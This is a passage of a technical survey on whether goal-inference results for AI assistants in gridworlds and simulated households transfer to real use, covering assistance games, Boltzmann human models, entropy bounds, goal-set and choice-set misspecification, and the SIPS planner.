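# How Well Results on AI Assistance in Small Simulated Domains Carry Over to Real Use

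## What assistance research studies and what it means for a result to transfer

Assistance research studies assistants, which are programs and robots that help a person reach a goal they haven't been fully told. An assistant's central task is goal inference, which means estimating what the person wants from what they do or say. Most of the experiments take place in gridworlds (maps of square cells on which figures move one step at a time), simulated kitchens and block-building games. These small planning domains, or toy domains, contain few objects, and the researcher knows all the rules and has fixed either the list of possible goals or the format every goal must take. People who use an assistant at home or at work bring goals that nobody has listed, and some of them change their minds halfway. It is hard to say whether results from the small domains hold for these people, partly because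 "hold" has several meanings, and a result can hold in one sense but not in another.

### Three gems and some locked doors

A person in a hallway wants one of three gems. The yellow gem is in a room to the west. The red and blue gems are in separate locked rooms in the east wing, which is also locked. An assistant watches the person walk. It can save the person a detour by fetching a key and unlocking a door before they arrive, but it does not know which gem they want. It has to decide which door to open and how long to watch before it starts.

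This is a simpler variant of a gridworld puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used the puzzle to test how well a program that only watches can infer goals. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) added a helper that can collect keys and unlock doors, and gave it four gems to choose between.

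### The assistance game

The standard formal description of such a case is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game for two players, a human and a robot, with these parts:

- a set of states (where both players stand, which doors are open, who holds which key);
- two sets of actions, one for the person and one for the assistant, with a rule for how the actions change the state;
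- a hidden goal, written $\theta$, which chance picks at the start from a distribution both players know, and which only the person sees;
- one reward that both players receive, and that depends on $\theta$ (say, minus one point for every step until the person holds the right gem).

The definition has changed little. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already defined a similar problem with a finite set of goals, such as the dishes a cook might want to make, though it treated the person as part of the environment and not as a player. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially the 2016 definition, as does *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), whose running example is a person and a robot stacking blocks into one of two possible Tetris shapes.

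Because the reward is shared, the assistant gains nothing by pursuing any aim except the person's, and the person has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who makes two items, paperclips or staples in any mix, before a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51, a person working alone would make two staples. A robot that treats this as expert behaviour would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The person's best behaviour in the game therefore differs from their best behaviour alone, and an assistant has to guess which of the two it is seeing.

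Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that there is an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief (the probability it gives to each possible goal), so the assistant can forget the rest of the history. The equivalent one-player planning problem has one hidden state for each combination of world state and goal, so having three gems as possible goals triples the number of hidden states compared with having one.

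In practice, few researchers solve the whole game. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons in the 2024 paper. An exact solution is intractable in general, and it assumes more strategic skill than people may have. Researchers usually write down a fixed account of how a person with a given goal acts, then compute the best response to it. This account, called the human model, is the source of much of the trouble with transfer.

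### How the assistant models the person

The commonest human model is Boltzmann rationality, which Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, trace back to work by Luce from 1959. People mostly choose good actions and sometimes choose bad ones, and the worse an action is, the less often they choose it:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

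Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$ for someone with goal $g$. In the gem puzzle, it is minus the number of steps still needed after that move. $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the person moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person approaches perfect play. If the person has two possible moves, one on the shortest path and one that adds two steps, then at $\beta = 1$ the good move is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the bad one, so the person takes it 88% of the time. At $\beta = 3$ the ratio is about 400.

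Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same formula covers a wide range of human behaviour besides walking, including corrections, comparisons, spoken instructions and switching the robot off. In each case the researcher has to state which options the person was choosing among. That set is often implicit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the researcher can get it wrong.

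Each of the three gems starts with a probability of one third. The person first steps east, which someone who wants red would do with probability 0.45, someone who wants blue with 0.45, and someone who wants yellow with 0.10. The person then turns north, towards the red room, and the probabilities of that step are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, in the same order. Bayes' rule multiplies each gem's prior by the probabilities of the observed steps and rescales the results to sum to one. The priors are equal, so they cancel.

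| Gem | Step east | Step north | Product | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Blue | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Yellow | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

(The columns for the two steps happen to sum to one. They need not, since each entry comes from a different imagined person.)

The assistant still has to choose which door to unlock. Suppose that unlocking the east wing saves the person four steps if the goal is red or blue, and that unlocking the red room saves six steps but only if the goal is red. After the first step, unlocking the wing saves 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 steps on average and unlocking the red room saves 0.45 × 6 = 2.7, so the assistant should unlock the wing. After the second step the figures are 3.8 and 4.3, so it should unlock the red room. *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (Shen, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses this rule,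 multiplying the steps an action would save by the assistant's belief in the goals it would help with. In the paper's worked example with two candidate goals, the assistant's belief in the true one rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 within a few moves, the assistant fetches a key and opens a door, and the person's route shrinks from 17 steps to 11.

If an assistant counts its own actions as evidence of what the person wants, it can mistakenly conclude from having stood still so far that the person has a goal that requires no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by treating the assistant's actions as interventions and updating only on what the person does.

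These calculations take the human model as given, and a poor model makes the inference much worse. Suppose the person wants blue but absent-mindedly takes one step that fits red and adds two steps to the path to blue. That slip counts about 7 to 1 against the true goal at $\beta = 1$, but 400 to 1 at $\beta = 3$, where the assistant may need many more observations to recover. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that, in general, the likelihood of the true reward after a suboptimal choice falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. It is safer to set $\beta$ too low than too high. Assuming flawless behaviour is worse still. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that this assumption tolerates no misspecification, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds.

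The Boltzmann model is a sensible default, but it treats mistakes as independent, and people's mistakes have patterns. Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence. In a gridworld case in *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further off, and an assistant using the Boltzmann model infers that the person cares little for the larger one. Across the simulations in that paper, using the wrong model hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Mistakes can also happen in planning. In the 2020 gem puzzles of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a figure uses its first key to get closer to the gem and then finds that it needed two other keys. The figure carried out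 a bad plan well, so a model of random slips in single actions describes its mistake poorly.

### Why researchers work in small domains

The main advantage of a simulated domain is that the researcher knows the true goal. In the gem puzzle, the program that runs the experiment picked the gem, so it can check the assistant's guess at every step. It can also run the same map with and without help and measure the difference. Outside the laboratory, nobody has a record of what a person really wanted, and nobody can repeat the same situation exactly.

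A short list of goals also makes exact inference possible. In their 2024 experiments, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could run through every goal and every setting of the human model, so the inference had no sampling error. Cost is another consideration, and Laidlaw and colleagues aimed to design an environment in which academic laboratories could afford training.

Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019) made the fullest explicit case for a small domain in *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* They argued that commercial assistants are poor platforms for research because they need a great deal of world knowledge, hundreds or even thousands of engineers maintain their code, and their owners have money at stake in them. Minecraft, a game about placing blocks on a coarse three-dimensional grid, has simple physics and few types of object. Researchers can script the execution of a task once they know what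 it is, so they can focus on the more interesting problem of finding out what the player wants. The game also had 91 million monthly players in October 2018, some of whom might enjoy teaching an assistant. The assistant's mistakes can be harmless in the game, and Szlam and colleagues asked that they also be amusing, so that players would keep playing.

They considered it science fiction for an assistant to ask what a gargoyle is and work out the answer from the reply. Language models have since made such conversations ordinary, but the argument about experimental control does not depend on that. They also made a neglected claim about transfer, which they acknowledged was an empirical bet. Although the number of possible block structures is astronomical, they expected real requests to cluster on a tiny fraction of them, so an assistant could be useful without handling everything. If that is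 also true of office work, a short list of goals may cover more requests than the number of possibilities suggests.

Each of these conveniences also makes the small domain different from real use. The goal is known because the researcher chose it, and mistakes are amusing because they do no harm.

### Five changes between the laboratory and real use

Social scientists call the general problem external validity. *External Validity* (2015) quotes Campbell and Stanley's classic 1963 formulation of it as the question of which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this to experiments with AI users, lists short artificial tasks among the threats to external validity, and advises researchers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. For assistants,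 five changes matter: from simulated to real people, from listed to unlisted goals, from assigned to self-chosen goals, from harmless to costly mistakes, and from short episodes to long use.

Researchers build simulated people with the same methods they use to build the assistant. In Shen and colleagues' main experiments, the simulated person followed exactly the policy that the helper assumed, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. They then tested the helper with a simulated person who makes random moves. This is a fair check, but a noisy-choice model already allows for random moves, and real people also act out of habit. Laidlaw and Dragan report that in some environments the Boltzmann noisy-choice model predicts human behaviour no better than a random baseline.

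When the person's goal is missing from the assistant's list, the calculation does not reveal the omission. Suppose the person in the hallway wants none of the gems and is walking to a window in the east wing. The same two steps produce the same table, and the assistant is 71% sure of red. More evidence cannot correct this, because the missing goal has a prior of zero and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, argue that the standard game fails in conversation for the same reason. Their shopper begins with "buy cake ingredients", narrows it to a vanilla cake for twelve, rules out dairy after a question, and later names brands. The assistant could not have inferred the complete goal at the start, because the shopper did not have one yet. Even a very long list can leave goals out. The Minecraft building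 experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, but all of them are grids of blocks. In some real uses, though, the list does cover every goal. One of the test domains of Fern and colleagues is a tool that predicts which folder a computer user is heading for, and the folders on a disk are known.

Real people with ordinary goals also behave differently depending on whether they chose the goal themselves. Russell and Grimes, in *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, recruited 401 people in 2005 to search the web from their usual place, partly for answers the researchers wanted and partly for things they wanted to know themselves. Sessions on people's own tasks lasted 287 seconds on average, against 154 for assigned ones, but people typed fewer distinct queries (1.36 against 1.83) and pressed the back button about twice as often. An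 assistant that had learned its human model from the assigned sessions would overestimate how many queries people type on their own tasks and would misjudge what a long pause means. Some of the gap may come from the kind of search, since the assigned tasks were searches for local information, products and images while people's own tasks were general web searches. The study also predates modern assistants. However, the gap is large, and the product searches alone averaged 152 seconds.

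Whether an assistant should act on a good guess depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Fern and colleagues prove some of their strongest results in a restricted model where the assistant's actions never hurt the person, so guessing is always worthwhile. In the gridworld used in *MindZero* (2026), guessing late limits how much the assistant can help, and guessing wrong early carries a large penalty. In the gem puzzle, if the assistant's belief is 0.71 and a correct guess saves six steps, unlocking the red door is worthwhile as long as a wrong guess wastes fewer than about fifteen steps. If a wrong guess would jam the lock permanently, the assistant should wait or ask, even though its belief is the same. High accuracy in goal inference is therefore of little use to a developer who doesn't know how much harm the errors would do.

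The last change is how long people use the assistant. A gridworld episode ends after a few dozen moves, and its goal stays fixed. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people and AI use together, warns that novelty can bias studies lasting minutes or hours, and that over longer periods people come to see the system differently and change how they deal with it. The person in the hallway might learn to veer towards the right door early, as a signal, or to stop fetching keys. Either habit would make the original human model out of date. Novelty can also lower an assistant's ratings. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a longitudinal study of a tool for writing science threads on social media, in which users rated the tool as more useful after a period of familiarisation than when it was new, partly because they had learned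 to customise its prompts. These ratings do not measure how much effort the tool saved.

A result can hold under one of these changes and fail under another. An assistant with a well-fitted $\beta$ may interpret real walkers' movements as accurately as simulated ones and still open the red door for everyone who heads for the window. An assistant that handles unlisted goals well in conversation may be useless where a single error deletes a file. The changes also interact, because people who care about their own goal may forgive fewer mistakes, and rare, serious errors are more likely to occur in a long trial. Researchers can therefore locate the cause of a failure by changing one condition at a time, whereas a field trial that changes all five may show only that the assistant failed.

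## Theory: how the number of possible goals limits an assistant

An assistant that can work out which of three gems a person wants may still fail when there are three hundred possible goals. Computing the best help may take too long, the person's actions may not contain enough evidence to identify one goal, or the person's goal may be missing from the assistant's list. Theoretical results on these limits of computation, information and coverage show that a long list causes less difficulty than one might expect, and that omitting even one goal can cause much more difficulty than a long list does.

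### Computation: the hard cases are strange ones

Fern and colleagues studied a planning problem in which the assistant sees everything except the person's goal. They proved that, even when every action has a completely predictable effect, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some strategy for the assistant reaches a given average reward within a set number of steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and no known method solves such problems in time that grows as a fixed power of their size.

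The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. In the puzzle, two players take turns setting the true-or-false variables in a formula made of many clauses, and the solver must decide whether one player can always make every clause true, whatever the other does. In the assistance version, each clause is a possible goal. The person secretly picks a clause at random, then sets their own variables by tossing coins. The assistant sets the remaining variables and earns a reward if the secret clause comes out true. It can be certain of the reward only if its replies make every clause true however the coins fall, which is the same condition as in the puzzle. A program that always found the best help could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

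Fern and colleagues call these cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones. A person who tosses coins reveals nothing about the goal until the episode is over, when it is too late to help, whereas someone walking down a hallway gives evidence with every step. The hard cases also don't need many goals. A formula with 400 clauses has only 400 goals, and the difficulty comes from the number of ways to fill in the variables, so the theorem is poor evidence that long lists of goals are hard to plan for.

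For ordinary cases, Fern and colleagues use the same shortcut as in the gem puzzle, weighting each action's benefit under each goal by the probability the assistant assigns to that goal. This ignores the value of waiting to learn more, but it replaces one very hard problem with an ordinary one for each goal. The work grows in proportion to the number of goals, which is manageable for 226 folders but infeasible for the $10^{400}$ block structures in the Minecraft experiment. With that many goals, an assistant needs a method that doesn't go through them one at a time.

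### Information: each wrong offer halves the possibilities

To prove that a simple assistant does well, Fern and colleagues restricted the problem so that the assistant offers to help with one action before each of the person's actions. If the person considers that action a good step towards their goal, they take it and gain one point. Otherwise they ignore the offer, take some other good step, and lose nothing. An assistant that knew the goal would have every offer accepted, so the number of rejected offers is the number of points an assistant misses by not knowing it.

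The assistant in the theorem follows a simple rule. It keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done so far. For each action it could offer, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals which that action would serve, and it offers the action with the largest total. Fern and colleagues proved that the average number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the goal distribution:

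$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong offers}] \;\le\; H(p) = \sum_g p(g)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(g)}$$

The proof needs only a few steps:

1. Let $W$ be the total prior probability of the goals still on the list. At the start, $W = 1$.
2. Suppose the assistant offers action $a$, and the person rejects it and does $b$. People in this model always accept good help, so the assistant can cross off every goal for which $a$ would have been a good step. It can also cross off every goal for which $b$ is a bad one.
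3. If the goals served by $a$ made up at least half of $W$, crossing them off leaves at most half.
4. If they made up less than half, then so did the goals served by $b$, because the assistant chose the action with the largest total. All the surviving goals are among those served by $b$, so again less than half of $W$ is left.
5. After $n$ wrong offers, $W$ is therefore at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal $g$ is always on the list, so $p(g) \le 2^{-n}$, which means that $n \le \log_2 (1/p(g))$.
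6. Averaging this limit over all the goals, weighted by how often people have them, gives the entropy.

The table below shows how slowly the limit grows as the number of possible goals increases. Two rows use test domains from Fern and colleagues, a simulated kitchen with 8 recipes and a computer with 226 folders. The last row uses the size of the Minecraft goal set, and the others are invented for comparison.

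| Possible goals | How often people want each | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 recipes | equally often | 3.0 |
| 226 folders | equally often | 7.8 |
| 226 folders | one folder half the time, the rest equally often | 4.9 |
| about a million | four common goals 90% of the time, the rest equally often | 4.3 |
| $10^{400}$ block structures | equally often | 1,329 |

Doubling the number of equally likely goals adds only one wrong offer to the limit. A million goals of which people mostly want four are easier for an assistant to handle than 226 folders that people open equally often, because the number of goals affects the limit only through their entropy. This gives some support to Szlam and colleagues' bet that an assistant can manage an astronomical number of possible requests if real ones cluster on a few.

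The average does not show how much the number of rejected offers varies between users. Someone whose goal has a probability of one in a thousand may have to reject up to ten offers, while someone with a goal that half of all users share rejects at most one.

The limit on wrong offers is also useful only if it is much smaller than the number of steps the person takes. If a recipe takes thirty steps, three wrong offers are a tenth of the total. A folder four clicks away leaves room for only four offers, and all four could be wrong without exceeding a limit of 7.8. A designer therefore needs to compare the bits of uncertainty with the number of chances to help.

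No cleverer rule could do very much better in general. Fern and colleagues describe a case where each step is a choice between left and right, every sequence of choices leads to a different goal, and all the goals are equally likely. Any assistant then guesses wrong half the time, which for eight goals means 1.5 wrong offers on average, compared with the limit of 3. They left open where the true worst case lies between half the limit and the full limit. They proved that the simple rule is the best possible when each goal allows only one good action at each point.

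A gridworld experiment also found that programs need more evidence when there are more possible goals. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trained programs on demonstrations of a figure moving towards each goal on a 9-by-9 grid, with needless turns added. The programs then saw part of a new path and had to name its goal, which was always on their list of possible goals. After a tenth of the path, the version that simply learned to copy the demonstrated actions had an F1 score (a measure of correct classification that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.80 with two possible goals, 0.59 with four and 0.42 with six. After three tenths, the scores were 1.00, 1.00 and 0.84. Scores varied a good deal between tasks, but seeing a little more of the path made up for most of the effect of adding goals.

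### Coverage: the fourth gem

An assistant rarely knows how often people want each goal, so it has to work with a guess. Call the true prior $p$ and the assumed one $q$. The halving argument still works if the assistant adds up $q$ instead of $p$, so a person with goal $g$ rejects at most $\log_2 (1/q(g))$ offers. Averaging over the goals people really have gives a new limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{wrong offers}] \;\le\; H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_g p(g)\,\log_2 \frac{p(g)}{q(g)}$$

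The added term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. It is zero if the guess is right. If the assistant knows nothing and treats all $N$ goals as equally likely, the two terms add up to $\log_2 N$, so with 226 folders it makes no more than 7.8 wrong offers.

Now put a fourth gem, a green one, in a room beyond the red room. Suppose people want green one time in ten and each of the other gems three times in ten. The entropy is 1.9 bits. The added cost depends on how much probability the assistant gives to green, with the other three sharing the rest equally:

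| Assumed probability of green | Added cost in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (correct) | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 |
| 1 in a million | 1.5 |
| 0 | infinite |

Being wrong about green by a factor of a hundred thousand costs one or two extra offers on average. Leaving it out removes the limit entirely. (The assistant doesn't make infinitely many mistakes, because the walk ends, but it may be wrong about every step until then.)

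Suppose the person wants green and starts with the same two steps as before, east and then north. Someone who wants red is equally likely to take those steps. The person then walks past the red door. Someone who wanted any one of the three listed gems would take a step like that with probability 0.05, compared with 0.6 for someone who wanted green.

| Person's position | Green missing: belief in red | Green at 1%: belief in red | Green at 1%: belief in green |
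|---|---|---|---|
| After the first two steps | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| One step past the red door | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Two steps past the red door | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

If green isn't on the list, the human's step past the door doesn't change the assistant's beliefs, because the step is equally unlikely under all three listed goals and cancels when the assistant rescales. A strict assistant that crosses off every goal a step doesn't fit would at least end up with an empty list, a sign that a goal may be missing. An assistant with a noisy human model never runs out of goals, because it can treat any step as a mistake. The Boltzmann model's tolerance for mistakes is useful, but it also makes missing goals harder to detect.

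A designer can allow for goals nobody has thought of by giving a 1% probability to "something else" and modeling it as a person who moves in each of the four directions with probability 0.25. In this example, the probability of "something else" reaches 76% after the person takes four steps past the red door, compared with two steps for a goal the designer had included. After those four steps, the assistant has good reason to stop offering to unlock the red door, but it still can't predict where the person is going.

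In the folder tool, where the list of goals is complete, Fern and colleagues gave every folder some probability by mixing a uniform distribution into the learned prior. In general they assumed that the assistant knows the set of goals, and they acknowledge that it isn't clear how to learn that set by watching users, since nobody observes a goal directly. They add that an incomplete list can still be useful, which is true as long as the assistant can tell when a user's goal isn't on it. Methods that propose new goals, for example from conversation, are meant to add the missing goals.

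### Can an assistant notice that no goal fits?

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) developed a more refined form of "something else" for a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot considered goals that combined moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. It estimated $\beta$, the number that sets how reliably the person chooses well, together with the goal, whereas most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. If some combination explains what the person did, that combination gets a high $\beta$. If none does, $\beta$ is low for all of them, as though the person were acting at random, and the robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input.

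The method worked as intended for two goals when twelve people guided the robot's arm through the movement by hand. When they tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, a goal the robot could not represent, it spread probability evenly over all the mixtures at the lowest values of $\beta$.

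The researchers then had people start from a different position themselves, while the arm's start and end points stayed the same. Some of the movements that kept the cup away from the body now also kept it away from the laptop, and from these the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The robot also raised something like a false alarm when people wanted the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once, so a single demonstration gave no clear answer even though the goal was on the list. All twelve demonstrations together did give a clear answer.

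In another study, twelve participants pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. When they corrected something the robot couldn't represent, the version that estimated $\beta$ ended up closer to the desired movement than the version that fixed it. When they corrected something it could represent, the two versions didn't differ significantly. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the version that estimated $\beta$, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction it can't represent avoids learning something wrong from it, but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

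The researchers had assigned the goals and shown each participant the movement to teach. They had also labelled corrections as explainable or not, and used them to teach the robot what a low $\beta$ looks like. An assistant in open-ended deployment has no such labels. Bobu and colleagues also note that the more goals a robot can represent, the more easily one of them will fit by accident, and the more input the robot needs to detect that none is right. A longer list therefore makes a missing goal less likely but harder to notice, and the entropy bound doesn't account for this added difficulty.

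### Wrong assumptions about the person

Even with a complete list of goals, the assistant can misjudge what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because she hasn't noticed the plain bag, which is cheaper and contains more. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

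One study tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which routes a person can take. In four 20-by-20 gridworlds, a simulated person demonstrated a route past patches of lava, choosing from a different set of routes than the robot assumed. In most cases the error didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter, and under some conditions helpful and harmful errors cancelled out exactly on average. The damage was greatest when only the robot thought the best route was possible and the person had other routes that the robot didn't know about. The average loss was then 2.06, against 0.23 when the robot's set also included every route the person could take. In the worst examples, the person chose the better of two bad routes, which was the worst route in the robot's set. The robot wrongly concluded that the person preferred long routes through lava, when the person wanted to avoid them.

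Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people have many options. Their results support this advice, although it doesn't help the shopper who missed the plain bag. However, they drew most of the sets of routes at random, whereas real oversights have patterns. When they gave the simulated person a more natural bias, considering only routes that end at the square marked as the goal, one missing route was enough to mislead the robot badly.

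The most general results concern inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves which errors this inference tolerates. To find the best behaviour for the person, the Boltzmann model works as long as the person's most likely action in every situation is the best one, whatever the exact probabilities. To rank all possible behaviours correctly, the model can have the wrong $\beta$ but no other error. The earlier warning against setting $\beta$ too high still applies, because the theorems assume unlimited data and an assistant in a hallway observes only a handful of steps. The results also don't cover habits such as usually taking the longer route to work, where the person's most likely action isn't the best one.

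None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate. The discount rate is how much less a person values a reward for each step they have to wait for it. Suppose a person discounts by 10% a step and can have a reward worth 5 after one step or a reward worth 10 after eight. They take the near one, because it is worth 4.5 to them now and the far one is worth 4.3. An assistant that assumes a discount of 5% would expect the opposite choice, because it calculates those values as 4.75 and 6.6. To explain the person's choice, it has to conclude that they value the near reward more, or the far one less, than they really do. A wrong assumption about how the world responds to actions causes similar errors.

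In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how large these errors can be, using a distance between rewards that is 0 if two rewards rank all behaviours identically and can rise to 1. If the discount rate is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be within a distance of less than 0.5 from the true one, and at 0.5 the two are almost unrelated. They also proved that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can produce a very different inferred reward. They cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to recover both the reward and the human model from a single data set, which limits attempts to learn the human model from the same data instead of assuming it.

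These results cover the worst case, and some of the worst cases are harmless. A person who is almost indifferent between left and right chooses each about half the time, so a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Under the distance, this counts as a complete reversal, but the person loses very little by it.

The worst case also depends on which rewards are possible. If the assistant knows that only a single event carries any reward, such as picking up one particular gem, the 2022 theorems about the discount rate no longer apply, because the discount rate has no effect on which route is best. Many small planning domains have goals of this kind. An assistant with a wrong discount rate could therefore pass every test in the gem puzzle and fail with a person who is weighing several things against each other.

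Developers can reduce some of these errors by learning from demonstrations how people pursue each goal. Elhadad and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that always preferred certain routes. Their programs recognised the goals almost perfectly, while an older method that assumed optimal behaviour performed close to random guessing. The approach needs demonstrations for every goal, so it can correct the model of human behaviour only for goals already listed.

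### When wrong help has a price

The entropy bound assumes that a wrong offer has no cost. Fern and colleagues justify this for their folder tool by noting that a wrong shortcut doesn't increase the user's "physical" cost, but this excludes the time the user spends reading the suggestion. Few people would want an assistant that makes an offer at every opportunity, however weak the evidence.

The proof also depends on people always accepting good help. Someone who wants the red gem may turn down an open door because they would rather do it themselves, or because they didn't see it. The assistant in the theorem would then permanently rule out red, and the rest of the proof would fail. A more cautious assistant would lower its belief in red without ruling it out. If people accept useful help 80% of the time, a refusal lowers a belief of 0.71 in red to 0.33. If they accept it only half the time,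 the belief falls to 0.55. Refusals are still informative, but they no longer halve the possibilities. Fern and colleagues have no comparable bound for the general problem, in which people may ignore good help and bad help can hurt.

Deciding whether to make one particular offer is much easier. Let $b$ be the benefit of an offer the person wants, $c$ the cost of one they don't want, and $p$ the probability that they want it. Staying silent is worth zero. An offer is worth $pb - (1-p)c$ on average, which is positive when

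$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

Suppose a good offer saves 10 seconds. If a wrong one wastes 5, the assistant should make the offer when $p$ is above 5/15, or 33%. If a wrong one wastes 30 seconds because the person has to undo something, the threshold is 30/40, or 75%. At $p = 0.71$, the offer saves 5.7 seconds on average in the first case and wastes 1.6 in the second. If wrong offers waste no time, as in the theorem, the threshold is zero.

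Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* made this kind of reasoning central to interface design, using a scheduling assistant called LookOut as the main example. An assistant can also ask a question first, and it should do so more often when a mistake does more harm. If a question takes 2 seconds and always gets a correct answer, asking is the best choice for $p$ between 20% and 60% when a wrong offer wastes 5 seconds, and between 20% and 93% when it wastes 30.

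The rule uses the probability that an offer will help, and one offer can serve several goals. After the two steps in the hallway, the assistant assigns probability 0.71 to red and 0.24 to blue. Unlocking the east wing helps with both, so its probability of helping is 0.95, which is above the 75% threshold even though unlocking the red room falls below it. A designer with a long list of goals can therefore look for offers that serve many of them.

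If no such help exists, a long list delays the assistant. Suppose all the goals are equally likely at first, and each step the person takes doubles the odds of the true goal against all the others together. The assistant then has to watch this many steps before an offer that serves only the true goal is worth making:

| Number of goals | Wrong offer costs 5 seconds | Wrong offer costs 30 seconds |
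|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 226 | 7 | 10 |

The growth is again slow, but a person who needs only four clicks to reach a folder will get there before the assistant is sure enough to help. The entropy bound doesn't include this loss because it measures rejected offers in a setting where waiting is never necessary.

The rule also depends on an accurate probability. Suppose 30% of the people who start with those two steps want something that isn't on the list. The true probability of red is then about 0.50, and an offer that saves 10 seconds is worth making only if a wrong one wastes less than about 10 seconds. The assistant still assigns red a probability of 0.71, so it calculates a limit of about 24 seconds.

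## Experiments in gridworlds and simulated households with a short list of goals

Since 2020, researchers have tested goal inference in gridworlds and simulated homes where the person's goal comes from a list of a few, or at most a few hundred. Programs play most of the people in these tests. Some tests stop once the assistant has named the goal, while others measure how much time its help saves.

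### Recognising the goal of someone who plans badly

Because the Boltzmann model accounts poorly for bad plans, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues replaced it in 2020 with a model of a person who thinks ahead for a while, acts, and then thinks again. Their program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), imagines many such people and checks which of them behave like the real one:

1. The program makes ten guesses for each possible goal. A guess consists of a goal and a plan, and the plan is empty at first.
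2. If a guess's plan has no next step, the program extends it by imitating the person's planning. It draws a random limit on how many positions the person considers (38 on average), searches towards the guessed goal until it reaches that limit, and adds the resulting path to the plan. The search usually moves on to the position that seems closest to the goal, but sometimes it picks another.
3. The program compares the plan's next step with what the person did, and multiplies the guess's weight by the probability of that observation.
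4. It adds up the weights of all the guesses that share a goal, which gives the probability of that goal.
5. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the light ones and copies the heavy ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal that is close to where the person is now, or rework a plan from the point where it stopped matching.

The second step saves most of the computation. An assistant using the Boltzmann model normally has to work out the value of every position for every goal before the person moves. SIPS plans only when a guessed plan runs out of steps, and only as far ahead as the imagined person would.

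In one example, a figure wants the blue gem and wastes its only key on the first of two doors. SIPS inferred that the figure wanted blue when it turned towards that door, and still inferred blue after the key was gone. A program using the Boltzmann model inferred that the figure wanted red. An older method, which compares the observed path with the shortest path to each goal, went back to treating all three gems as equally likely, because the figure could no longer reach the gem it wanted.

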